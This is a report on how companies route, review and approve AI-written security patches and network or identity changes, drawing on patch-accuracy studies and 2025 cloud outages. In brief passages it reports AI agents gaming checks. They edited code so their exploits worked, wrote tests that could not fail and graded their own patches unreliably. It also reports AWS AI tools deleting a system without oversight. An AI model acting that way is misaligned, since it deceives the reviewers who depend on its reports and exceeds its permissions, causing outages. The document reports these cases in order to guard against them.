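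OpenAI warns in its description of the routing step that "assignment is not acknowledgment." The person assigned an issue may be on holiday or think it belongs to another team. They acknowledge the issue by replying and accepting it as theirs, and they still have to decide whether to approve the fix. OpenAI promises a verified owner for every finding on the same page, but nearly one in ten assignments in the sprint was not accepted.

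OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a later version of the page, adds that marking a finding as done does not show that anyone independently verified the deployed fix. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, for companies that want to copy the process, recommends measuring where findings stall before they reach someone who can fix them. It makes the application and platform teams jointly responsible for linking systems, code and owners, and for keeping those links current.

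In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman calls it an "anti-goal" to produce more findings that people must validate, since more findings won't help if they only lengthen the queue. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its next sprint. These researchers don't own any of OpenAI's services, so each flaw they find will need to go to someone who does.

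### Owners, the security team or a central board

Instead of relying on owners, a company could have its security team or a central board approve every change. There is little direct evidence comparing the three for AI proposals, so the choice depends mostly on what each group knows, what it stands to lose and how much time it has.

Security staff know which flaws attackers are using, they can apply one standard across the company, and they have no product deadlines to meet. But they know less than a service's owner about how customers use it. In many companies they also run the AI system that writes the proposals, so under separation of duties they can't approve them.

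Workload is another difficulty. If a company had 40 services and 400 proposals a week, each needing 15 minutes of review, the reviews would take 100 hours a week. That would be two and a half hours for each of 40 service owners, but 20 hours for each member of a five-person security team, who would also need time to learn how the 40 services work.

A central board is better placed to notice that two teams plan to change the same network on the same night, or to weigh one department's outage against another's risk. But it meets on a schedule, so it is poorly suited to handling flaws that attackers can exploit within hours. Few board members will have read the code, and each can assume that someone else has.

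Owners make the best default approvers because they know their systems and can divide the work among themselves. Their weakness is that an outage hurts them immediately, while a break-in may never happen or may harm customers instead. An owner with a product launch on Friday has a reason to leave a security fix until Monday. The security team should therefore set the deadline for each decision and be able to escalate late ones, but the owner should still decide whether to approve the change. A board can write the rules and decide on the few changes that affect much of the company.

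The Canadian Digital Service, which builds online services for Canada's federal government, divides the work in roughly this way. Team leads or their delegates assess and fix the software they manage, and a central platform team regularly checks whether they are following the patching standard. If no fix exists, a more senior manager must approve a workaround or accept the risk. The same rule would be sensible when a fix exists but the owner refuses or postpones it, because that also leaves the flaw open.

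### Where the owner rule strains

A library shared by many services can have dozens of affected owners. When the library comes from outside the company, its maintainers approve the patch and each company approves its own installation. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes this division for the PHP flaws of October 2026. PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release, while security companies prepared protections. The maintainers couldn't know how the new version would affect a particular company's invoicing service, so the owner of that service still had to decide whether to install it.

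For a library written inside the company, the team that maintains it should approve the code, and each service owner should approve the move to the new version. If services pick up new versions automatically, the library team is in effect a platform owner, because its approval changes every service at once. If 40 services use the library, getting every owner to sign off would take weeks, and each might rely on the other 39 to check the change. Two people should approve it instead, one from the library team and one from a service that depends heavily on the library. The other owners should get notice and a fixed time to object. A staged rollout, which installs the new version on a few services first and widens only if nothing breaks, gives them another chance to spot problems.

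Conversely, under the working rule, the platform owner approves a firewall rule that affects only one service, even though the service owner bears the damage. The service owner should therefore decide whether to accept the interruption. The platform owner should first confirm that the rule affects nothing else, because a service owner usually can't see that. If the platform owner finds a second service behind the same address, the change needs a new tier.

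Some services have no owner, often because the team that built them has dissolved. Ahlgren and colleagues note that the most suitable owner may have left the company, and that organisations usually escalate unowned software to make sure somebody takes it. The manager whose budget pays for the service is a reasonable first contact, and should appoint an owner before anyone approves a patch, since otherwise nobody will be watching if the patch breaks something. If the flaw is too dangerous to leave that long, the platform owner can isolate the service from the network in the meantime. The last person who edited the code should not become its owner by default, because that would be unfair and would discourage people from fixing old software.

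One person who owns both the service and the platform can give a single approval without breaking separation of duties, as long as somebody else proposed the change. Strict approval needs two people, even when one person holds both roles. The company then needs a second approver who understands the system, such as another engineer or an outside contractor it has chosen in advance.

Two owners can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose the network owner wants to block invoice uploads at once, while the invoicing owner wants to keep them open until the month-end billing run finishes. The threat of attack and the loss of revenue may both be real. Each owner should write down what harm they expect and how soon. They may then find a narrower measure that both can accept, such as blocking uploads from everyone except the customers in that run. If they can't agree by the deadline, a manager responsible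 for both the service and the network should decide.

### Joint approval, deputies and time limits

Joint approval works best when each person answers a different question. The platform owner might decide whether a permission change is safe for the shared role, while a service owner decides whether the service can run without the permission. Both can review at the same time, and the change goes ahead only if both agree. If they answer the same general question, each may rely on the other to check the change, so a second approval doesn't necessarily add scrutiny.

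Every approver needs a deputy, named in advance, who has the same access and wasn't involved in the proposal. Choosing whoever is least busy won't work if that person doesn't know the system. When Rigby and colleagues adjusted Meta's reviewer suggestions to favour people with lighter workloads, code authors accepted reviewers with reasonable expertise but often passed over the top suggestion when that person lacked experience. An on-call engineer can be a deputy, but the company should state which tiers that person may approve.

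Approvers should have separate deadlines for acknowledging a proposed change and deciding on it. The Canadian Digital Service sets time limits for installing patches based on how severe the flaw is and whether a ready-made way to exploit it is public. The approver needs an earlier deadline to leave time for testing and deployment. In this table, the first two columns follow the Canadian schedule, and the other two are suggestions.

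| Flaw | Patch installed within | Acknowledge within | Decide within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical, public exploit | 24 hours | 1 hour | 6 hours |
| High severity, public exploit | 48 hours | 4 hours | 1 day |
| Critical, no known exploit | 7 days | 1 day | 3 days |
| High severity, no known exploit | 2 weeks | 2 days | 1 week |

If the approver doesn't acknowledge the proposal in time, it goes to the deputy, and if the deputy doesn't respond either, it goes to their manager. If someone acknowledges the proposal but doesn't decide by the decision deadline, it also goes to the manager. Silence must never count as approval, because the busiest owners would then approve the most changes without reading them. It shouldn't count as refusal either, because the flaw would stay open even though nobody chose to accept the risk.

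The manager at the end of this chain usually can't judge the patch itself. They can find someone who can, give that person time by postponing other work, or accept the risk of waiting and sign their name to that decision. If the same owner's proposals keep escalating, that owner probably has more than they can review, and more reminders won't help.

### Routing the invoicing changes

The invented invoicing proposal, with its third change split in two, would go to these people:

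| Change | Who approves | Who must confirm something first |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Patch the preview program | Invoicing service owner | Nobody else |
| (b) Block the upload path | Invoicing service owner | The network's platform owner confirms that the rule affects only invoice uploads |
| (c) Issue new credentials for the shared role | Cloud platform owner and a deputy | The reporting and archiving owners confirm that their services work with the new key |
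| (c) Narrow the role's permissions | Cloud platform owner and archiving service owner | The invoicing and reporting owners list the permissions they use |

Approval of the firewall rule has moved from the platform owner to the service owner, while approval of the new credentials stays with the cloud platform owner, who can see all three services that use the key. If the archiving owner hasn't replied by the deadline, the platform owner can't assume the archiving service is ready. The proposal goes to the archiving owner's deputy and then to a manager, who must choose between risking an archiving outage and keeping a possibly stolen key in use for longer.

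## What a service owner checks before approving a patch

Once a patch reaches the right service owner, they have to decide whether it is correct. AI-written patches for complicated flaws are often incorrect.

### How often AI patches are wrong

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the most pessimistic figures. The password manager company chose six recently disclosed flaws in open-source software, including Linux and Chrome. Fixing each one required changes in several places. One OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each made 540 attempts to fix each flaw, using nine prompts and three working set-ups. The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which a model seemed to have looked up the real fix, and classified the remaining 6,080.

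| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, with no wrong changes to anything else | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but other behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw still open, new flaw added, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers named the study FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". They had expected more than 67 per cent in the top row. Real bug reports sometimes contain wrong information, and the researchers deliberately put wrong information in some prompts. The share of fully correct patches rose to 31 per cent when the models received only carefully checked guidance, and fell to 15 per cent when the guidance was wrong about the cause or the fix.

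The security consulting firm Trail of Bits replied in September with the post *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. The firm pointed out that two of the prompts, which produced 22 per cent of the data, told the models to apply the wrong fix. In 36 per cent of the attempts, the models could not build or run any code. Both models used their default reasoning settings rather than the highest ones. The share of fully correct patches also ranged from 3 to 60 per cent depending on the flaw, so the average depends heavily on which six flaws the researchers picked.

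Trail of Bits then looked only at attempts in which the model could run code and had not been told to apply the wrong fix. Of the 3,067 patches from those attempts, 2,634 (86 per cent) blocked the exploit supplied with the flaw, which is a working demonstration of the attack.

These are good reasons not to treat 26 per cent as a general success rate. But 86 per cent can't replace it, because blocking one exploit is much easier than fixing a flaw, as Trail of Bits acknowledges. The firm doesn't say how many of the 3,067 patches were fully correct. It also has a stake in the answer, since it runs an AI patching programme with OpenAI.

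A more careful test gives a result between the two. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best agent fully solved 59 per cent, the average was 45 per cent, and all 11 failed on the same 67 flaws. This set was also hard, because the researchers chose flaws whose cause lies some way from where the program crashes. Raising the budget from $5 to as much as $25 per flaw improved the best agent's result by only about two percentage points.

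People get fixes wrong too. Trail of Bits checked client developers' first fixes for 2,265 flaws, and 12.5 per cent did not fully resolve the problem. Those flaws were different from the ones AI tried to fix, so the figure doesn't show how much better or worse people are than AI.

Many flaws, though, need changes to only one line or a few neighbouring ones, and AI can be especially good at fixing these, according to Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Success rates are also rising. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that the best set-ups correctly patched about 45 of 63 test flaws in early 2026, compared with 33 for a 2025 set-up. An owner can't use these averages to decide on a particular patch, but for a complicated flaw it would be reasonable to start from roughly even odds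 that the patch is correct.

### Why blocking one exploit is not enough

An exploit shows one way to reach a flaw, and a patch can block that way without fixing the flaw. Shen and colleagues describe a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a command has many inputs, mruby's compiler should pack them into a list, but a wrong number in the compiler sometimes prevented this. The part of mruby that runs the program then read an ordinary value as a list and crashed.

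The developers corrected the number, while an AI agent added a check where the crash occurred. The check stopped the reported crash, but a similar command could still trigger the flaw, and some commands that didn't crash could now silently use the wrong inputs.

This kind of patch is so common that passing the exploit test gives a reviewer hardly any reason to approve. The best agent in that study blocked the supplied exploit for 207 of the 213 flaws but correctly fixed only 126. Before running the exploit, a reviewer would expect 59 per cent of the agent's patches to be right (126 / 213). Among the patches that pass, the figure rises only to 61 per cent (126 / 207). Failing the test is still a very good reason to reject a patch.

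Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, set out what each common test can establish.

| Test | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|
| Build | The program still compiles |
| Exploit | The known attack no longer causes a crash |
| Existing tests | Behaviour that somebody already tested still works |
| Tests that the maintainers wrote for this fix | The program does what its developers intended with inputs close to the flaw |

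PHP's range() function, for example, lists the values between two ends, and it crashed when one end was a number and the other an empty list. PHP's maintainers corrected the faulty check. A more defensive patch raises an error whenever the two ends are of different types. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But the defensive one also rejects a number paired with a digit stored as text, which PHP is supposed to accept, and only the maintainers' new test catches this mistake.

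*AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that researchers tested AI patches for 112 real bugs. Patches from the newest model they tried stopped the crash about 90 per cent of the time but passed the maintainers' tests about 61 per cent of the time.

A patch that stops an exploit but breaks part of a feature can still help a company under attack, because blocking the exploit that criminals are using today gives the company time to make a better fix. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance. That goes too far for a company under attack, but the danger is real, so an owner who approves such a patch should approve it as a temporary measure and keep the finding open.

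### Six checks, in order

1. The exploit works on the old version and fails on the patched one.
2. Variants of the exploit fail too.
3. Normal use still works.
4. The change is no larger than the flaw requires.
5. The rollout starts small.
6. The exploit fails on the live system.

Software can run most of the first three checks, so nobody needs to spend time reading a patch that fails them.

The service owner checks that the exploit worked on the old version, because otherwise its failure on the patched version is no evidence that the patch works. Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) reports that AI agents edited source code to make their own exploits work, then reported the flaws they had just created. The company therefore runs every exploit against the original code. Some flaws depend on timing, so Le and colleagues ran each exploit ten times. If the program won't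 build or a component is missing, the result is inconclusive and should not count as a pass or a fail.

Good variants of an exploit are based on the cause of the flaw. An attacker might send the same harmful input by another route, or use another function that handles the same data. *ContraFix* (2026), a study of AI repair, recommends searching for sibling functions that change the same data or apply the same format rule. Fuzzing, which automatically generates large numbers of altered inputs, can find more. Shen and colleagues ran one fuzzing tool for ten minutes on each flaw, starting from the known exploit, and found a median of 33 new variants. When the tests included variants, the best agent's pass rate dropped from 97 to 82 per cent.

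A patch can block every variant of an attack that anyone tries and still be fragile. More than a third of the patches that 1Password counted as fixing the flaw only tried to cut off the route to a dangerous operation. One flaw was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where text from users could reach a component that runs it as code. Both models often neutralized selected characters in the text, but the correct fix was to replace the component with a restricted one. So it's worth checking whether the dangerous operation is still there and what now stands between it and an attacker.

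To check that a patch hasn't broken normal use, a service owner can start with the existing tests, but comparing the program's output before and after the patch catches more problems. Shen and colleagues found that without this comparison, the agents' average score would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. They examined all 18 of one agent's patches that failed only the comparison and found that every one was wrong.

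They had the advantage, though, of comparing each patch with a version they knew to be correct. A service owner has only the old, vulnerable version to compare against, so some differences will be intended, and someone has to explain each one. The owner can also supply real inputs, including strange ones, which the AI system usually lacks. *ContraFix* recommends testing valid inputs at the limits of what the program accepts, because those are the ones an overcautious patch is likely to mishandle.

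A valid patch can fail a test because the test is wrong, so someone should read the test before rejecting the patch. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) corrected its scores after finding that five of its tests rejected valid fixes, and the correction raised every model's score by 3 to 7 points.

The fourth check requires a person to read the code. In one PatchBench task, an agent stopped a crash in nDPI, a tool that analyses network traffic, by deleting the whole block that extracts details about encrypted connections. But a smaller patch isn't always better. The most common mistake was adding a short check near the crash without fixing the cause. This accounted for 41 of the best agent's 81 patches that blocked the exploit but were still wrong.

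The owner should compare the patch with the diagnosis. Each changed line should relate to the diagnosed cause, and the patch should fix that cause. The owner should check edits to existing tests especially carefully, because rewriting a test is an easy way to make it pass, although a correct fix sometimes requires a new expected result.

This reading often reveals problems that tests don't. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge (accept into the main code) roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a general coding benchmark's tests. The AI agents tested dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, so the proportion may well be lower now.

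Some faults appear only under real traffic. An AI agent and the maintainer of freenginx, a web server, separately fixed the same memory flaw in it. According to Trail of Bits, whose engineer directed the agent, both fixes introduced the same crash, which happened only if a request timed out at the wrong moment. A staged rollout has a fair chance of exposing such a fault while it affects few users, provided someone is watching. The owner should decide beforehand when to stop the rollout, for example if crashes or rejected files increase.

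A rollout without problems is weak evidence that the flaw is gone, because ordinary customers don't attack the service. The last check is therefore to run a harmless version of the exploit on the live system. One reason to do this is that merged patches may not be running on every machine, as OpenAI discovered with its own. The tester also has to make sure that the exploit reaches the patched code, because a temporary firewall rule could block it first and make a useless patch appear to work.

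### What belongs in the evidence packet

The approver receives an evidence packet with each proposal. It covers the flaw, the exact change, the test results, the expected effects and how to reverse the change. The AI system that wrote the patch can assemble the packet, but a person or another system should also check each item.

| Item | What it contains | Who or what confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Its cause, how an attacker reaches it, and a working exploit | A run of the exploit on an untouched copy of the code |
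| The exact change | Every changed line in the software, its tests and its settings | The code-review program, which compares the two versions itself |
| Test results | Results before and after the patch, plus a list of what nobody tested | The company's build system, which runs the tests and keeps the full output |
| Expected effects | What users will notice, and which inputs the software will now refuse | The service owner |
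| The way back | How to restore the old version, and what protects the service meanwhile | An engineer who has tried it |

A service owner first checks whether the diagnosis of the cause is correct. In the FLAWED study, wrong guidance about the cause or the fix roughly halved the share of correct patches compared with carefully checked guidance. An approver who accepts a mistaken diagnosis will also look for the fix in the wrong place.

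Models do not assess their own patches reliably. In the FLAWED study, models graded their own work, and Trail of Bits notes that their grades matched those of human reviewers in only 65.9 per cent of the cases that people checked. They did better on whether the original flaw was gone (87.7 per cent) than on whether the patch had added a new one (70.5 per cent). A model's assurance that a patch is safe is therefore least reliable on whether the patch has added a new flaw, which is also the hardest question for the owner to test.

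Having a second model check the first is useful, but it doesn't prove that a patch is right. The two models in the study disagreed about 36.8 per cent of the patches, and they can also miss the same error. The official Linux fix contained a small counting error that created a new flaw, and 248 of the AI patches repeated it. The automatic grading caught it in only 24 of them. A patch can therefore resemble an official fix and still be wrong.

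Someone should also check what the tests prove, because a packet full of meaningless passes can look very thorough. Cloudflare found agents writing tests that could not fail in any meaningful way, such as one proving that a function for running commands runs commands.

### Practice at Cloudflare and in Patch the Planet

Cloudflare checks its own code with a series of AI agents. One model looks for flaws and a different one checks the results. By June 2026, the first model had flagged 20,799 suspected flaws, and about 12,057 of them remained after validation. After another tool added its findings and the system removed duplicates and low-risk cases, engineers had 7,245 findings to act on.

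A fixing agent then adapts the draft patch to the project's style and runs the relevant test before and after applying it. If the test still fails after the patch, the system blocks the change and calls in a person. Even when everything passes, the agent never merges its own code, and a human must review it before it is merged. Cloudflare's reason for this rule is that a model patching freely will fix a security flaw while breaking an unrelated feature.

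The agent needs about five minutes per flaw, so it can write 80 patches in under seven hours. At 45 minutes each, a person would need 60 hours to review them. In Cloudflare's example, people first review the patches for the ten or so most dangerous flaws, and those patches are live within five days. The rest follow over 15 to 20 days.

The design is sensible, and other companies could copy it. But Cloudflare, like OpenAI, doesn't report how many patches its reviewers rejected or how long they spent on each.

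Patch the Planet, the programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits run for open-source projects, has published more about what reviewers did. AI agents write the patches, Trail of Bits engineers direct the agents and check the results, and each project's maintainers decide whether to accept them. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 64 public submissions and 37 merged patches at the launch in June. By 14 September, maintainers had decided on 186 of 240 submissions and merged 126.

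Of those 126 merged submissions, 33 received security-related revisions during the maintainers' review, either to repair the fix or to extend its coverage. Security engineers had already checked these patches, so a second review by people who knew the code improved about a quarter of them. This is probably the best available evidence that a service owner's review can improve a patch that a specialist has already approved.

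The number of unmerged submissions is weak evidence of poor quality. Maintainers closed 60 without merging them, but explicitly rejected only four on technical grounds. Other work had replaced 36 of the 60.

Two rounds of human review missed some mistakes. Trail of Bits searched about 33,500 later changes to the same projects for repairs to its patches. It found at least 15 bugs that the patches had introduced, but no exploitable security flaws. In go-jose, a library for encrypting and signing data, a patch for a crash exposed a gap in an existing check, so the library accepted some encrypted messages whose key length didn't match their stated encryption method.

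### Whether judging a patch takes as much work as writing one

The research paper behind the FLAWED figures, which Wheeler quotes, objects that a reviewer can be confident in a patch for a complicated flaw only if they understand the code at least as well as someone who could have written the fix. If most AI patches are wrong, reviewers will spend most of their time rejecting "an avalanche of unnecessary code".

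A rough calculation shows when the objection holds. Suppose a person needs W hours to write a correct patch and R hours to review one, and a share p of AI patches are correct. On average, the owner must review 1/p AI patches to find a correct one, which takes R/p hours. A handwritten patch takes W + R hours, because a second person must review it.

If reviewing a patch takes as long as writing one, R equals W. The AI route then saves time only if W/p is less than 2W, which means more than half of the AI patches must be right. At 26 per cent, the AI route takes about 3.8W, nearly twice the 2W for a patch written by hand. At 59 per cent, it takes about 1.7W, slightly less than by hand.

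The calculation assumes that reviewers catch every mistake, that people write correct patches first time, and that reviewing one patch doesn't help with the next. The last assumption biases the result against AI, because someone who has just rejected one patch for a flaw will judge the next one faster. Automatic checks also remove many bad patches before a person sees them. In the PatchBench study, only about 7 per cent of the best agent's patches that passed every check left part of the cause unfixed. But those checks relied on a known correct version, and few companies have tests that good.

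Reviewing AI patches should save time when the flaw is simple or the tests are strong. When the flaw is complicated and the software is poorly tested, an engineer who knows the code should usually write the patch instead, using the AI system's exploit and variants as tests. It would be reasonable to switch to the engineer after rejecting two versions of the AI patch.

Anthropic, whose model was one of the two in the FLAWED study, similarly advised 1Password to verify patches by running them rather than reading them, and to keep people who know the subject as the final reviewers. An owner still has to allow enough time for that. If a flaw would take a day to fix by hand, 15 minutes is unlikely to be enough to judge someone else's fix.

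### Reviewing the invoicing patch

The details and figures in this example are invented. The AI system's diagnosis is that the preview program follows links inside an uploaded invoice, including links to files on the server. Its first patch rejects any invoice that contains the text "file:", which is how a link to a server file begins. The service owner's team confirms the diagnosis by running the exploit on an unpatched copy of the service, then tests the patch with 12 variants of the exploit and 500 recent invoices.

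| Check | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | Works before, fails after | Works before, fails after |
| Variants | 3 of 12 still copy a server file | All 12 fail |
| Normal use | Rejects 14 of 500 real invoices | Accepts all 500, but 2 lose a logo |
| Size of change | 4 lines | 11 lines, plus an unrelated library update |

The first version of the patch rejects invoices that contain "file:". An attacker can get past it by encoding the link so that those characters don't appear, and it also blocks several honest customers who write phrases such as "Our file: 2231". The owner sends the patch back with the encoded links it missed and the legitimate invoices it rejected.

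The second version stops the preview program from following any links, so it loads only images embedded in the upload. This removes the dangerous operation instead of trying to recognise attacks. It also covers invoices that arrive by email, which the AI system had not mentioned but which go through the same preview program.

Two customers' logos no longer appear in the preview because their invoices link to an image on their own websites. No test can determine whether that is acceptable, so the owner decides that it is and asks the support team to tell both customers. The library update is unrelated to the flaw, so it becomes a separate proposal, and the team repeats the tests without it.

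The owner then approves the 11 lines. The new version handles 5 per cent of previews for an hour, and the rollout will stop if the share of failed previews doubles. The share doesn't double, so the team extends the patch to every server.

The firewall rule is still blocking uploads during the live retest, so an attack from outside would fail whether or not the patch worked. The tester instead sends the exploit to the preview program on each server from inside the company's network, aiming it at a harmless marker file rather than the real credentials. The preview contains nothing from the marker file. Once the platform team lifts the firewall rule, the tester repeats the attack from outside.

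The patch can't undo an earlier attack. Previews made before the patch may still contain copies of server files, so the owner opens another proposal to find and delete them.

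## What a platform owner checks before approving network and identity changes

A faulty firewall rule or role change can stop dozens of services at once, while a faulty patch to the invoicing service harms mainly that service. Some of the affected services may belong to owners who never heard about the flaw the change was meant to fix. The change can also reach every server within seconds and lock out the engineers who would have to undo it. So the platform owner has to check whether the change is right, how it will spread, and how anyone could reverse it if the sign-in system stopped working.

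Three outages from 2025 illustrate these problems. The operators' reports don't mention AI, so they don't show how often AI proposals are wrong, but a bad setting does the same damage whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare's firewall holds part of each web request in memory and checks it for signs of an attack. In early December 2025, the company's engineers began raising the limit on the size of that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect customers from a critical flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Cloudflare (2025) reports that they released this change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new limit, and because customer traffic didn't depend on the tool, the engineers made a second change to switch it off.

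That second change went through a system that sends settings to every server within seconds. On Cloudflare's older servers, it triggered a years-old bug that made them answer requests with error messages. The change went out at 08:47 UTC on 5 December and reached the whole network by 08:48. Automated alerts followed at 08:50, and traffic was back to normal at 09:12. The fault lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28 per cent of the web traffic Cloudflare handles.

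A reviewer would probably have approved the change because it turned off a tool that no customer used and the engineers followed the standard procedure, although nobody had applied that procedure to this kind of rule before. A staged rollout would have limited the damage. The alerts came three minutes after the release, so even a five-minute pause after the first few servers might have been enough, if the alerts tracked those servers separately.

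InfoQ (2026) reports that Cloudflare used to send out DNS records and security rules in the same way. After a similar outage in November, the company had planned to release settings in stages, but it hadn't finished the work. It later built Snapstone, a system that by default releases configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback, and announced in *Code Orange* (2026) that the programme was complete. The safety work also led to an outage on 20 February. Cloudflare (2026) traces it to a change that automated the removal of customers' internet addresses, which staff had previously done by hand. A proposal meant to make the platform safer therefore needs the same review as any other.

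### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud uses a system called Service Control to check whether the sender of an outside request has permission and is within their quota, the amount of use they are allowed. Google's full incident report, reprinted on its customer Ventrata's status page as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a quota check that engineers added on 29 May. They released the code region by region without trouble, because the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy record arrived.

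On 12 June, such a record arrived with some blank fields. Google's database copied it to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed in all of them. Engineers found the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the faulty check within 40. In one large region, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Google (2025) reports that the whole outage lasted three hours. It describes the faulty record as an automated update, but neither report attributes the update to AI.

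Google's engineers had not put the new check behind a feature flag, a switch that would have let them turn it on for a few internal projects first. Google believes such a trial would have caught the bug. Rejecting records with blank fields would probably have prevented the outage too, and copying the record to one region first would have limited it to that region. The region-by-region release of the code was falsely reassuring, because a staged rollout tests only the code that runs during it.

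The outage also hit the tools Google's customers would have used to respond to it, including the permissions system, the web console for managing cloud services, and the monitoring service. Rented servers that were already running stayed up, but customers could make changes only intermittently. Google's status page was down too, which delayed its first public notice by about an hour.

### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

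Microsoft Entra is the sign-in system many companies use for email, documents and other programs. It issues refresh tokens, which keep users signed in without asking for their passwords again. On 18 April 2025, Microsoft discovered that it had been recording some users' tokens in an internal log that should have contained only details about the tokens. It cancelled those tokens as a precaution. According to the company's statement, quoted in Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025), the cancellation accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked.

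Many organisations automatically block accounts that such alerts mark as high-risk, so the alerts locked people out. In TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts*, one administrator describes about half a dozen blocked users who had little in common and no other signs of risk. Microsoft did not say how many users were locked out. It said the alerts went out over five hours on 20 April, although one affected administrator's log shows the problem a day earlier. An account could stay blocked after the alerts stopped, until someone cleared the risk, for example by resetting the password.

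Microsoft did not identify a missing check in its statement. Cancelling the tokens of a few test accounts first, with the usual alerts and blocking rules switched on, would probably have revealed the problem. An approver would not have found it by reading the proposed change, because cancelling exposed tokens is sensible and the damage came from another system's reaction.

AI tools made the changes behind at least two outages at AWS. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* cites a Financial Times report that engineers had let the tools act without oversight, and that one outage lasted 13 hours. The tools had an operator's permissions, and Amazon made peer review compulsory only after the incidents. Amazon blames user error in setting up access controls.

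### Four steps for a network change

Careful reading might have caught Google's blank fields, but probably not the other two faults. The platform owner should therefore approve how a change takes effect as well as what it contains. For a network change, that involves four steps.

1. Find out what traffic the change affects.
2. Run the rule in log-only mode.
3. Apply it to a small part of the network first.
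4. Make it reverse automatically unless someone confirms it.

A firewall rule has a filter, which selects traffic, and an action, such as blocking it. The platform owner can run the filter over recorded traffic to list everything the rule would have blocked. The owner should sort this list by sender and service, because a rule that matches only 0.1 per cent of requests may still match every request from one customer. Routing changes have no filter, so the owner compares which machines can reach each other before and after the change.

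Automatic defences may also react to a change. OpenAI describes an outage in which its infrastructure provider removed network routes during maintenance, cutting connections between OpenAI's services. A second round of errors occurred when the provider's protection against traffic floods switched on in more regions and dropped traffic.

In log-only mode, the rule records matching live traffic without blocking it. This gives no protection, so if attackers are already using the flaw, the owner may be able to wait only 15 minutes before turning on blocking. A rule that separates two parts of the network can stay in this mode for weeks, long enough to show whether it would block a monthly backup. But log-only mode can't show what happens after a block. A program that loses its connection may retry hundreds of times a second and overload something else.

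The first stage of the rollout should actually block traffic, but only on one firewall or at one site. The owner should choose a place that will receive traffic matching the rule, because an hour without errors at an office that never uses the affected service doesn't show that the rule is safe.

Automatic reversal protects against changes that shut out the person who made them. The engineer applies the change with a timer, for example ten minutes, and the device restores its earlier settings unless someone confirms the change in time. The timer has to run on the device because the change may cut the device off from the server that manages it. The engineer should also confirm over a new connection, because one that was already open may keep working after the change has shut everyone else out.

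Automatically reversing a rule that blocks an attack reopens the attacker's way in. Someone should be ready to confirm such a rule before the timer runs out, and an alarm should sound if nobody does.

The owner also needs to know what happens if the rule's data is corrupt. After their outages, Cloudflare and Google decided that more of their systems should "fail open", which means letting traffic through when a check breaks. That makes sense for a quota check, but if a check on who may read customers' files fails open, anyone can read them, so a short outage is usually better.

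### Four steps for an identity change

Identity changes are harder to test because people and programs use some permissions very rarely. They can also be slow to undo. OpenAI reports that a system-wide permissions update on 2 October accidentally included a very restrictive role, which overrode the existing ones. Users in the affected workspaces lost features such as search and the Codex coding agent. Engineers deployed a fix within the first hour, but some systems kept using stored copies of the settings from before the fix, and full service returned about six and a half hours after the trouble began. The same mistake made a recording feature available in some workspaces that had switched it off.

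The platform owner can take these steps before approving an identity change:

1. Find out who has used the permission and who will need it later.
2. Run new sign-in rules in report-only mode, which records whom they would have blocked.
3. Leave the emergency accounts untouched.
4. Replace credentials in an order that keeps services running and attackers out.

Report-only mode is common for sign-in rules but often missing for cloud role permissions. Where it is missing, the platform owner can give one service a copy of the narrowed role and watch for refused requests before changing the role for the other services.

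Emergency accounts, also called break-glass accounts, let a company back in when a mistake has locked out all its administrators. Microsoft recommends having two that permanently hold the most powerful role and don't belong to any individual. It also advises companies to exclude these accounts from their sign-in rules, so that a badly written rule can't block them too. An AI system that looks for unused permissions may well propose removing these accounts' permissions because the accounts are rarely used. The approver should refuse. Before any large change to sign-in rules, someone should check that at least one emergency account still works. Because these accounts are so powerful, every use of one should set off an alert.

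### What a usage log misses

A quarterly job may well need a permission that looks unused in a 60-day log. Suppose the job runs every 91 days and the platform owner reviews the log on a random day. The log misses the job's last run if it was more than 60 days ago, which is true on 31 of the 91 days, or about 34 per cent of the time.

The same calculation works for other logs and jobs.

| How often the job runs | Missed by a 30-day log | Missed by a 60-day log | Missed by a 90-day log |
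|---|---|---|---|
| Every 31 days | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Every 91 days | 67% | 34% | 1% |
| Every 365 days | 92% | 84% | 75% |

These figures assume that the owner doesn't know when the job runs. Comparing the job's schedule with the dates the log covers is often more useful than a percentage. If quarterly jobs run on 2 January, a review on 15 March with a 60-day log goes back only to mid-January and misses all of them.

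The owner can also use this calculation to decide how long to keep watching. If a quarterly job doesn't appear in 60 days of past logs, it last ran more than 60 days ago and is due again within 31 days, so 31 days of report-only mode will cover the rest of the 91 days between runs. If there is no report-only mode, the owner can remove the permission and spend the same 31 days watching for refused requests, with the old settings ready to restore.

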